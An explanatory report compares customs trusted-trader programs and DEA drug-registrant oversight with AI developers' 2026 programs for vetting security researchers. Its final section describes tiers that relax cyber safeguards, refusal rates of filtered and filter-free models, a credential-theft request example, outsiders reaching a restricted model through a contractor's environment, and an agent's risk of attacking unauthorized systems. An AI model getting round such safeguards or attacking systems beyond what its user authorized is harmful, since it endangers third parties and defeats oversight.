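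The two authorities usually begin by comparing their programs line by line, looking for differences in what each requires, how each checks it, and how each handles violations. Officials then accompany one another on validation visits, because two authorities can apply identical written standards very differently. One country's inspector might test a warehouse alarm, while another's only asks whether there is one.

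If both sides are satisfied, they sign an agreement and exchange the names, identification numbers and current status of their approved companies, normally with the companies' consent. When a shipment arrives from a listed company, the importing country's system matches the number and lowers the shipment's risk score. An authority can also rely on its partner's inspection of a foreign factory instead of sending its own staff.

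The EU recognizes foreign trusted-trader status only for safety and security. The Council of the European Union requires the foreign criteria and obligations to be equivalent to the EU's, and normally expects the same treatment for EU companies in return. Mutual recognition agreements exclude AEOC status, presumably because a trader who knows one country's customs rules may not know another's.

Programs also have to stay comparable after countries sign an agreement. In the agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom, an annex reproduced by the law firm Travers Smith commits both sides to keeping their standards compatible for applications, assessment, approval, monitoring, suspension, reassessment and revocation. Without compatible standards for the last four, a company could lose its status with one side for something the other ignores.

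When an authority suspends a company it has certified, it normally tells its partner, which then stops giving the company benefits. The company can still export, but its goods go through ordinary risk assessment. A partner that finds drugs in a certified company's container can usually withdraw the benefits itself and inform the other authority. The main weakness is that the partner keeps treating the company as safe until the first authority acts. AI developers would face the same delay if they ever recognized each other's approvals.

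### What happens after an incident

In its January 2026 report, GAO examined what CBP did when CTPAT members were connected with security incidents, such as seizures of drugs, weapons or counterfeit goods. In CBP's records for fiscal years 2020 through 2024, it found 480 such members, about 4 percent of the total, and roughly 2,200 incidents. Two-thirds of these members were connected with only one incident.

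A connection doesn't prove guilt, because CBP sometimes logs every member that handled a shipment before it works out who was responsible. Air and sea carriers make up less than 1 percent of members but accounted for 61 percent of the involvements, probably largely because they transport other people's cargo.

CBP's guidance requires a formal analysis after every incident that involves a member. CBP staff carried out 35 analyses in five years, fewer than 2 for every 100 incidents. Officials told GAO that staff do an analysis only when the program's leaders ask for one, and that the guidance was out of date. It is reasonable not to investigate every incident, such as each discovery of a counterfeit handbag in an airline's hold, but CBP had no written criteria for deciding which ones to investigate.

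In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in a case involving one air carrier. CBP recorded, without explanation, that staff would not analyze the incident. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and a new incident occurred the same day. By the end of September, there had been 76 incidents since reinstatement, and GAO found no further action against the carrier in the available data.

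Some of the later increase may come from better counting. CBP started to log fentanyl ingredients and small trademark violations at about that time, and recorded incidents involving members roughly quadrupled in a year. But the two-year wait before the suspension came earlier, and officials did not change the carrier's status during it even though they had the first seizure on record.

It is unclear how often CBP suspends or removes members. Its database contained 166 records of suspensions and removals over the five years, which would amount to 35 percent of the 480 members if each record were for a different company. But GAO found 30 instances of duplicate records, seven instances of missing records, and at least one blank field in 99 of the 166 records. It judged the data too unreliable to measure enforcement, so the 35 percent is at best a rough estimate.

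Officials told GAO that they had also not projected the staff time needed to respond to incidents, partly because they did not expect members to have any. CBP had updated its minimum security criteria only once since 2001, in 2020, although the law calls for a review every year. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to write down the criteria for enforcement.

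### Do members get fewer inspections?

The main benefit CTPAT offers is a lower inspection rate, so CBP should be able to show that members get one. In 2017, GAO compared members' shipments with nonmembers' by air, truck, ship and rail for each fiscal year from 2011 through 2015. Members did not consistently have lower examination rates, fewer holds or shorter processing times, according to the passage quoted in International Trade Compliance Update's *US GAO issues report on C-TPAT program* (2017).

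This preliminary analysis doesn't prove that membership is worthless, because members may ship riskier goods or use busier routes. A fair comparison would match similar shipments. The data were also poor. FedScoop reported that GAO concluded CBP staff could not determine to what extent members were receiving their benefits.

CBP has since carried out GAO's 2017 recommendations, but GAO's 2026 report contains no new comparison of inspection rates. More than twenty years after the program began, there is still no good public evidence that a member's container is less likely to be opened than a similar one from a non-member.

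### Better behavior or better companies?

Members handled over half of imports by value but appeared in only about 1 percent of the roughly 215,000 cargo incidents that GAO counted. For several reasons, these figures are a poor basis for concluding that members are far safer than other companies.

Express delivery companies accounted for 81 percent of all incidents, and a fake watch in a small parcel counts as one incident, just as a container full of cocaine does. About 41,000 incidents remain without the express category. If all the members' incidents were among these, members would account for about 5 percent of them. The count of members' incidents is also incomplete because it excludes those that field offices discovered or that members reported themselves.

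Unequal inspection rates also distort the figures. If CBP opened members' containers half as often as similar containers from other companies, it would find about half as much contraband in them even if the true rates were equal. A program that reduces inspections as intended will therefore make its members look more compliant than they are, unless officers also inspect some shipments at random.

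Even a real difference would not show that certification made companies safer, because a company with good locks, careful records and a clean history can join with little effort, while a careless one has more to change and may never apply. To separate selection from improvement, researchers could follow companies from before they joined and compare them with similar companies that joined later. GAO's totals don't allow this comparison, and no public study seems to have made it. In November 2025 a working group of customs officials was still discussing how to measure the effects of AEO programs and mutual recognition, according to the WCO's *Towards more inclusive trade* (2025).

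A program that only identifies companies that were already careful can still be useful, because officers can spend more time on the rest. But customs would then have less reason to claim that its criteria improve security, and companies could fairly complain about paying to meet them.

### The cost to small traders

Much of the cost of certification is fixed. A company has to write procedures, train staff, secure its buildings and prepare for visits whether it imports ten containers a year or ten thousand. Suppose this costs $10,000 a year and certification saves an average of $20 per container in delays and inspections. The company would need to import 500 containers a year to break even, which is routine for a large retailer but unrealistic for a small furniture shop.

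Small firms therefore tend to stay out. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes* acknowledges that AEO status could make trade easier for them but that their participation remains low. Micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 61.89 percent of South Africa's AEO register, according to Freight News' *Towards more inclusive trade*, but this does not necessarily mean that a large share of them participate. Such firms are the great majority of businesses in most countries, so they could fill most of a register even if only a tiny fraction of them belonged to it.

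Larger companies find the process burdensome too. *CBP, Trade Community Working to Improve CTPAT*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that in 2023 a committee of trade representatives that advises CBP asked the agency for a standard, user-friendly set of documents to prepare for validation and revalidation. A trading company with no compliance department would presumably need these documents more than existing members do.

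Customs authorities have begun to adapt their programs to small firms. The WCO extended its 2025 standards to include the smallest firms and called for requirements that suit their needs. Under the new EU code, customs authorities are to consider a company's size when they apply the criteria. Small firms can also rely on outside expertise, because under the EU implementing rules published by Legal Guide, an applicant for AEOC status that contracts out its customs work meets the competence criterion if the contractor is an AEOC.

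Security requirements are harder to reduce safely, because a smuggler needs only one badly guarded warehouse, which may well belong to a small company. Customs can accept a locked door and a visitor book instead of an electronic badge system, but it still has to check that the company keeps the door locked.

Certification programs may also affect firms that never apply. CTPAT members must screen their business partners, so a small supplier may have to answer security questionnaires to keep a large customer. Under the EU's new customs code, a customs representative will need AEOC or Trust and Check status to offer its services in another member state, or to bring goods from online sales abroad into free circulation. Small customs agencies in those markets will then need certification to stay in business, rather than only to get faster service.

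## How are drug handlers registered, and why did diversion continue?

Unlike trusted-trader status, registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is compulsory. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, everyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses a controlled drug must register, and the drug should pass only from one registrant to another until it reaches a patient. The Supreme Court later called this arrangement a "closed regulatory system", a phrase DEA repeated in a revocation decision in the Federal Register (2025).

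About 1.7 million people and firms are registered with DEA. Some of them supplied the prescription painkillers that started the American opioid epidemic, so the closed system failed among customers DEA had approved.

### The public-interest test

The law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. Schedule II contains the most dangerous medicines, including oxycodone. Schedules III through V contain drugs the government considers less prone to abuse.

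The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires DEA to register a distributor unless it finds that registration would be *inconsistent* with the public interest, so the applicant gets the benefit of the doubt. DEA considers the distributor's controls against diversion, compliance with state and local law, drug convictions, past experience with controlled drugs, and anything else relevant to public health and safety. The test is stricter for a manufacturer of Schedule I or II drugs, because DEA must first find that registration *is* consistent with the public interest.

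Doctors and pharmacies first need permission from their state. DEA must then register them unless it finds that doing so would be inconsistent with the public interest. A validated end-user, by contrast, needs a committee's unanimous vote.

Researchers who want to use Schedule I drugs face a closer review, in which the health secretary examines their qualifications and the merits of the research plan. Officials therefore judge the end-use as well as the end-user. In marijuana research, a registered researcher can later change the plan without telling DEA if the type, quantity, source and storage of the drug stay the same. To change the source, the researcher gives DEA 30 days' notice and may go ahead if it doesn't object.

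Manufacturers and distributors may handle a Schedule I or II drug only if their registration names it. Under the U.S. Code, they must renew every year, while doctors and pharmacies renew every one to three years. A company needs a separate registration for each principal place of business and can't transfer a registration without DEA's written consent.

A corporation can get around the ban on transfers by buying the whole legal entity behind a pharmacy. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), the registration comes with the purchase, and nobody has to tell DEA. The new owner can then order as much oxycodone as it likes under an approval DEA gave to someone else.

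### What registrants owe in return

A registrant must secure its stock, keep records, and let DEA inspect its premises. It has one business day to report a theft or loss. Manufacturers and distributors also report their transactions in Schedule I and II drugs and some Schedule III drugs to a federal database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). DEA sets a yearly national production quota for each Schedule I and II drug, based on estimates of medical, scientific and export needs.

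Section 1301.74 of DEA's regulations also requires sellers to make a "good faith inquiry" before shipping to confirm that the buyer is registered. They must run a system that detects suspicious orders, and report those orders to DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern.

A registration shows a wholesaler that a pharmacy may buy oxycodone, but not how much its patients need. The pharmacy's orders are better evidence of that need, and the wholesaler sees them first.

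### What makes an order suspicious

Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler that supplied pharmacies across the country, lost its registration for failing to meet this duty. In 2008 DEA accused it of not reporting suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies for hydrocodone, another opioid. Masters settled the next year, paid $500,000 and built a monitoring system, according to Judge Pillard's opinion in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017).

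For each drug, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six months. Suppose the limit was 10,000 tablets and the pharmacy ordered 4,000, then 4,000, then 3,000 within 30 days. The program would hold the third order because it brought the total to 11,000. The program also held orders that came more often than usual or at odd times.

Comparing a customer's orders with its own past orders misses a pharmacy that has bought far too much from the start, and a large order that staff release can raise the limit for later months. The staff's investigation of held orders therefore mattered a great deal. Masters' rules required employees to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation independently, obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the most recent month, and check its file, including notes from any visits. If doubts remained, Masters was supposed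 to report the order and refuse to fill it.

Masters employees often did none of this. They deleted some held orders, and reduced others until the orders looked normal and shipped them without telling DEA. They filled others "with reservation". One Florida pharmacy explained its large orders by saying it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center. Masters accepted this without recording the homes' names or number of residents.

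DEA began a second case against Masters in 2013. An administrative law judge within the agency recommended against revoking its registration. She thought Masters had to report an order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs, and by that standard Masters had broken the rule only once. DEA's acting head disagreed and revoked the registration, reasoning that suspicion requires far less evidence than probability.

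The appeals court upheld the revocation in June 2017. It accepted that an order was suspicious once the program had held it for unusual size, frequency or pattern, and stayed suspicious until someone dispelled the suspicion. A wholesaler can report such an order and decline to fill it without investigating, but it must investigate and resolve every warning sign before shipping the order.

The court also agreed that the three signs in the regulation are only examples. At one pharmacy, customers paid cash for 85 percent of their controlled prescriptions. Another bought oxycodone from Masters for $39 when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was unclear how the pharmacy could make a profit unless someone was paying more. A wholesaler that knew such things could not ignore them because the order was of ordinary size. (An AI developer that monitors approved users would likewise have to decide when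 a flag becomes a report.)

The ruling made it harder for wholesalers to do nothing, but additional reports are useful only if someone reads them. National Law Review's *DEA Win Increases Pressure Wholesale Drug Distributors* predicted that almost all wholesalers would have to change how they reported, but doubted that the changes would help DEA.

### How many pills the system supplied

ARCOS recorded the surge in painkiller shipments as it happened. The Washington Post, which went to court for access to part of the database, found that companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 through 2012, or roughly 36 pills a year for every person in the country. DEA raised the national oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, about four and a half times as much.

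These totals don't show how much of the supply was diverted. The database records sales between registrants, and many of the pills went to patients whose doctors had prescribed them, appropriately or not. In an earlier review, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General noted that its data could not separate diversion from the abuse of legally obtained prescriptions.

Deaths are an imperfect measure too. Opioids were involved in 47,600 overdose deaths in 2017, but by then many victims had taken heroin or illegally made fentanyl, which never entered the closed system. The link to prescriptions is still strong, because nearly 80 percent of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid, according to research that the Inspector General cites.

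In 2007 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the oxycodone pill OxyContin, and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and were fined $634 million. In 2022, more than a decade after most of the pills had been sold, the three largest wholesalers, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, completed a settlement with state and local governments worth up to $21 billion over 18 years. The wholesalers did not admit wrongdoing.

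### Registration as a reference

Masters argued in court that the only check the regulations required on a customer was to confirm its DEA and state registrations. That would be a reasonable rule if DEA had investigated the customer carefully, but it usually had not.

DEA inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them, but rarely doctors, dentists or pharmacists. The Inspector General found that only two DEA field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies. The others registered any pharmacy with a valid state license. The application form asked about past discipline, but several investigators said that if an applicant had a valid license and reported none, DEA approved the application without checking with the state boards. One investigator said that some colleagues did not follow up even when an applicant admitted a problem.

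The wholesaler thus relied on DEA's registration, and DEA relied on the state's license. A license is weak evidence of how a pharmacy will behave once it can order opioids. DEA could hardly have visited all 1.7 million registrants, but it could have used their purchases to choose which ones to visit.

### Reports that nobody could find

DEA set up a database for suspicious-order reports in 2008. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to send such reports, but the Inspector General found reports from only eight in the database. All eight had broken the rules before and had signed agreements to report to headquarters. Under the regulation, everyone else had to report to a local field office, and DEA had no procedure for adding those reports to the database. When the Inspector General's staff asked several field offices for the reports, employees could not find them. One manager called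 the database a "joke", and field staff did not get access to it until 2017.

The ARCOS sales data were more complete but arrived slowly. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so DEA often waited a year for all the data it needed. A pharmacy that began buying huge amounts in January 2018 might not have stood out until 2019. ARCOS also omitted nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had detected in 949 fatal overdoses.

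This failure seems more serious than the light vetting, because DEA could not have predicted which of thousands of licensed pharmacies would become a *pill mill*, a business that hands out painkillers without a medical purpose, but it could have noticed a pharmacy that was already buying like one. DEA had required companies to supply much of the information for that purpose.

### Sellers who profit from the order

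The law relies on wholesalers to report their own customers, but a wholesaler earns money when it fills an order and may lose the customer when it refuses. At Masters, for example, employees trimmed suspicious orders and shipped the rest. This reduced the number of pills but kept the sale, and DEA never learned what the pharmacy had tried to buy.

The court didn't establish why employees did this. Laziness would explain some of the missing phone calls, but a company that only wanted to save effort could have reported and refused the orders without investigating them.

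Manufacturers had similar reasons to sell more. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002, and a presidential commission blamed aggressive promotion for the increase. Doctors wrote many of these prescriptions for real patients, so the resulting orders could look legitimate at every level of the supply chain.

### What the industry says in its defense

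Wholesalers can point out that DEA allowed the growth in supply. Manufacturers could not legally make more oxycodone than the quota permitted, and DEA raised the quota in most of the years in question. Each wholesaler also saw only its own sales, and only DEA could add together the orders from all of them. A pharmacy that split its purchases among five wholesalers could therefore look ordinary to each one.

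A national quota can't justify any particular order, although the point about separate sales is a good one. The quota limits how much the whole country may receive, whereas a wholesaler has to consider whether one pharmacy in Florida has a believable reason to order so much. Diversion can also raise the quotas meant to prevent it, since diverted pills add to the demand that officials use to estimate the country's needs. DEA has since cut the oxycodone quota, by 27 percent in 2017 and another 6 percent in 2018. Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 percent between January 2017 and August 2019, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019).

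The industry also complains that nobody knew what the rules required. According to FDA Law Blog, DEA explained its changing view mainly in conference talks, settlements and decisions about single companies, instead of writing a clearer regulation and inviting comments. McKesson's 2008 settlement let it ship a potentially suspicious order without reporting it if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. DEA later penalized the company for failing to report orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, as the law firm Frier Levitt recounts in *The Drug Enforcement Administration's Proposed Two-Option Format for Suspicious Order Reporting*.

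The reporting rules do seem to have been unclear. In the Masters case, DEA's own judge misread the reporting standard, according to the appeals court, and the Inspector General also urged DEA to define a suspicious order more precisely. Unclear rules could explain why an honest company failed to report a borderline order it had investigated, but not why a company would delete orders that its own program had held.

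Congress put the duty to report suspicious orders into the statute in 2018. Companies must now notify DEA's head as well as the local office, according to DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A*, and the reports go to a central database. In November 2020 the agency proposed a more detailed regulation, *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances*, which would let a company either report a questionable order at once or investigate it first. The wholesalers' trade association, HDA (2021), broadly supported giving companies this choice.

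The old definition is still in the regulation. Among the notices from June to early December, DEA (2026) lists a 60-day notice on suspicious orders in July but no final rule.

### How DEA removes a registrant

DEA has several ways to deal with a registrant that breaks the rules. It can send a letter of admonition for small record-keeping failures. For more serious failures, it can negotiate a written agreement, as it did with Masters in 2009, or encourage the registrant to surrender its registration. One field division obtained 134 surrenders in a regional operation against pharmacies.

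To revoke a registration against the holder's will, DEA first issues an *order to show cause*, which requires the registrant to explain why it should keep its registration. The U.S. Code allows revocation for a false application, a drug felony, the loss of a state license, exclusion from federal health programs, or conduct that makes the registration inconsistent with the public interest. The order must state the grounds and cite the laws involved. The registrant gets at least 30 days before it has to appear, and may submit a plan to correct the problem. It can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to DEA's head. The registrant can then appeal the head's decision to a court.

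In the meantime, the registrant can keep selling. From fiscal year 2010 through 2017, DEA's head took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving the judge's recommendation, according to the Inspector General. The average fell to 103 days in 2017, but that figure comes from only four cases. Long delays still occur. DEA issued an order to show cause against Hovic Pharmacy in Houston in October 2021 and revoked its registration in October 2025, as Learn Laws reports in *DEA Revokes Hovic Pharmacy's Registration for Unlawful Dispensing of Controlled Substances* (2025). The case took four years even though the pharmacy had given up its right to a hearing.

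In urgent cases, DEA can issue an *immediate suspension order*, which immediately bars a registrant from handling controlled drugs. To issue one, DEA must find an imminent danger to public health or safety. The suspension lasts until the case ends, including any appeal, unless DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

### Why DEA stopped using its fastest tool

DEA issued 59 immediate suspensions in fiscal year 2011 and only five in 2015. The number fell partly because DEA had ended two large operations against Florida pill mills, which had produced many of the earlier suspensions. But in the five years after 2012, DEA issued only one more suspension in Florida.

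A court case against Cardinal Health also made DEA's lawyers more cautious. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked an immediate suspension because DEA had not shown why the company posed an imminent threat. DEA presented more evidence later that month, and the judge let the suspension go ahead. According to DEA's lead lawyer on such cases, the judge said he would never have blocked it if he had seen all the evidence at the start.

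Investigators then found it harder to satisfy their own lawyers. In March 2015 they requested an immediate suspension of a California doctor who was trading opioids for sex with addicted patients. They had photographs and text messages, but the lawyers wanted the prescriptions and patient files. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors, and the doctor eventually went to prison. DEA did not issue even an order to show cause until September 2016. The lawyers were right that a suspension has to hold up in court, but nobody made sure they got the prescriptions and files they needed.

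Investigators also had little time for new leads. Headquarters gave each field division a yearly inspection plan and judged the division on completing it. The manager whose division obtained the 134 surrenders said her superiors did not appreciate the work because it was not in the plan.

In April 2016 Congress defined "imminent danger" for the first time in this part of the law. DEA must now show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur unless it suspends the registration. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, recalls press criticism that the change had hampered DEA. The change can't have caused the earlier fall in immediate suspensions. DEA issued ten in fiscal year 2016 and six in 2017, too few to show whether the change had an effect.

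The new definition does mean that a slow investigation can leave DEA unable to act quickly. A former acting head of DEA told the Inspector General that if the harm had occurred a year before investigators brought the case to the lawyers, they could not meet the standard and would have to use an order to show cause. The definition was still in the U.S. Code in September 2025.

### Coming back after revocation

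A registrant who lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day, and DEA then had to prove again why it should refuse. One doctor whose registration DEA had revoked for serious misconduct moved to another state and obtained a new one from a different field division, despite objections from the first division. In another case, the staff who had spent years on the original revocation were "worn out", a DEA lawyer said, and considered a milder agreement instead.

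Congress partly fixed this in 2021. DEA can now bar someone from registering, permanently or for a set period, if the person meets any ground for revocation and has a history of suspensions or revocations. Someone who has lost a registration only once may still be able to reapply.

DEA still decides these cases one registrant at a time. It lists 16 such decisions for October 2026, ten of them about individual practitioners. In September, it rescinded its action against a dentist, two months after publishing the decision, and withdrew the order to show cause.

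## How do AI developers vet security researchers?

No agency like DEA registers security researchers, so an AI developer that wants to help them break into software sets the criteria, checks the applicants and sells them access to the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both built such programs in 2026 and rewrote the rules several times that year. Google followed with its own in September.

### From invited partners to open applications

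OpenAI began in February with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI's filters sometimes misclassified ordinary security work as misuse and sent the request to an older model, according to its *Cyber Safety*. Individuals who passed an automated identity check could avoid many of these interruptions, and a few organizations got models that refused fewer requests.

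Anthropic began with companies it picked itself. On April 7 it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group that included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and had no plans to release the model generally. In the same month it opened the first Cyber Verification Program, to which anyone with legitimate defensive work could apply. The program was free and had a single level. It relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

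A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI added tiers to its own program. Applicants who offered more proof that they were professional defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse less security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI also started GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers, so its approach differed less from Anthropic's than these plans suggest.

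In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, based in more than 15 countries, to the first 50 or so Glasswing partners. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such models, which is too many for Anthropic to reach by inviting 150 at a time.

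In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a larger Cyber Verification Program in August, and Anthropic introduced the program's three current tiers in October. All three include Mythos models. By then, a bug bounty hunter with an ordinary paid subscription could apply to use Mythos Preview's successors with some safeguards relaxed.

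Google launched its Fairwind Program in September for trusted cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives priority to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google then offered selected members its new model without the usual cyber safeguards.

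With a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, Google mainly gave vetted defenders a head start. It limited the model to them at first, then opened it to paying developers and businesses in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). A customer wrongly approved for early access loses that advantage at the general release, but one wrongly approved for relaxed safeguards keeps them until someone withdraws the approval.

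Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, and customers who use Claude through its Foundry platform can apply to Anthropic's program too.

### Switching off filters or training another model

OpenAI launched its security service, Daybreak, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August it introduced two tiers for trusted users. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research and simulated attacks.

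Blue members use OpenAI's general models with the cyber filters switched off. These models still refuse some requests because OpenAI trained them to. Red members can use a separate model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced offensive work, such as linking several flaws into one attack or getting past a login check. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), removing the filters from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the share of these requests it completed only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0 percent. Saebo and colleagues traced nearly all refusals to filters, but both results can be true, because when a filter blocks a request first, testers can't see whether the model would have refused it too.

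One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a program that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A stolen cookie can let an attacker into someone's accounts without a password, and a tester may need to demonstrate this to a client. Of the four setups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the program. In May, OpenAI had said it would keep blocking credential theft for vetted users. At the top tier, that ban now seems to depend on whose computer the program runs on, which the request doesn't specify.

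The Red models have also become more capable. In May OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than its general model, but not to be much more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one test, but did worse on another that asked it to find and report flaws, perhaps because its reports were shorter. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November, outperforms the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. Someone wrongly approved for Red therefore now gets a model that is more capable as well as one that refuses less.

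OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers first and added identity and account checks. It also trained the model on a simulation of July's break-in at Hugging Face, so that it would attack only the systems its user specifies. Vetting can't prevent that kind of accident, because an honest customer's agent can still attack the wrong company.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier but varies how much its cyber safeguards allow. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of early December 2026.

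| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, and development of exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
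| Evidence | Identity or business check, and a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Two-step login; access keys replaced weekly | Stronger login, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
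| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Most security staff, including those who protect power companies or hospitals, need only Defense Access. Specialized Access is for the few teams that attack critical systems with permission, for example to test a flight operating system or the network that transfers money between banks. Anthropic reviews these teams' applications in depth with the US government. For current models, Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review.

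Anthropic doesn't give independent researchers Red Team Access, however good the evidence they provide. OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both of its tiers. Anthropic's rule makes it easier to require company devices and background checks, which someone working alone can hardly provide, but it excludes some skilled researchers from the tier that covers exploit development.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. A Specialized member may try to break into a power grid's control system but may not get help damaging the equipment. Anthropic also bans any request with stated malicious intent. That rule will catch criminals who reveal their intent, but the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign said their work was defensive.

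When the tiers began in October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now tries to decide on Defense Access in two days and takes longer on the higher tiers, where a mistake could do more harm. Red Team reviews currently exceed their two-week target because of high demand. While waiting, an applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it. An applicant who receives no access can reapply after seven days.

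Even a two-week review is quick compared with those by export and customs authorities. These authorities may also examine sites and accounts, while Anthropic relies mostly on documents.

### What counts as evidence of offensive work

The evidence for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. A penetration testing firm needs only one of the following in its own name:

- an accreditation from a recognized scheme, such as CREST
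- full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalog, the public list of known software flaws
- a recent credit in that catalog for finding a flaw

Some of these are harder to get than others. An accreditation scheme examines how a firm works, while a credit may require only one real discovery. A credit shows skill, but a skilled criminal could earn one too.

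A smaller firm with none of these must instead have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with recognized certifications. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A criminal could register a company and wait a year, but would still have to find two certified testers and produce believable evidence of work for a client.

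An in-house team has to show that its employer takes security seriously, through either a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. The team also names its leader, gives its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It supplies a certification, published research or a redacted report of its own. Government teams provide everything except the security certificate or evidence of a bug bounty program.

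Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a link to a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and Anthropic expects the name on the evidence to match the applicant's. The DEA often skipped this kind of check with pharmacies.

Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain which tasks they can't carry out with Red Team Access. Researchers who want to use Schedule I drugs must do something similar when they submit a research plan. In both cases, applicants must explain why they need the more dangerous item, because good credentials alone don't establish that need.

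### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen selected organizations, but in April 2026 outsiders reached it through a contractor's environment where it was already available. Stricter questions for applicants would not have kept them out, because they didn't have to pose as one of the selected organizations.

Later conditions address this kind of failure by limiting who can use an approved account and from where. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it required new partners to meet its security requirements before getting access. A Red Team member today must use accounts on its company's domain and company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic, and run background checks. It can add only people from the team named in its application. If it hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply for its own approval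 instead of using the client's.

Both developers have also tightened their login requirements. An attacker can steal a one-time code if an employee types it into a convincing fake website. *Phishing-resistant* login prevents this, for example with a hardware key that works only on the real site. OpenAI has required hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login in its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on December 15.

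On the same date, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys for Defense Access. It recommends that members' software authenticate through the company's existing systems and receive short-lived credentials, which a thief would have little time to use.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. In Claude Console, the service that companies use to manage their access, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If a member exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it removes the extra users. Administrators count toward the limit, so a company can't give them access without using seats.

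For other rules, Anthropic relies on the applicant's attestation, a formal statement that it carries out background checks and controls its devices. A customs inspector, by contrast, would ask to see the personnel records and the locks. A company that attests falsely may keep its access until an incident exposes it.

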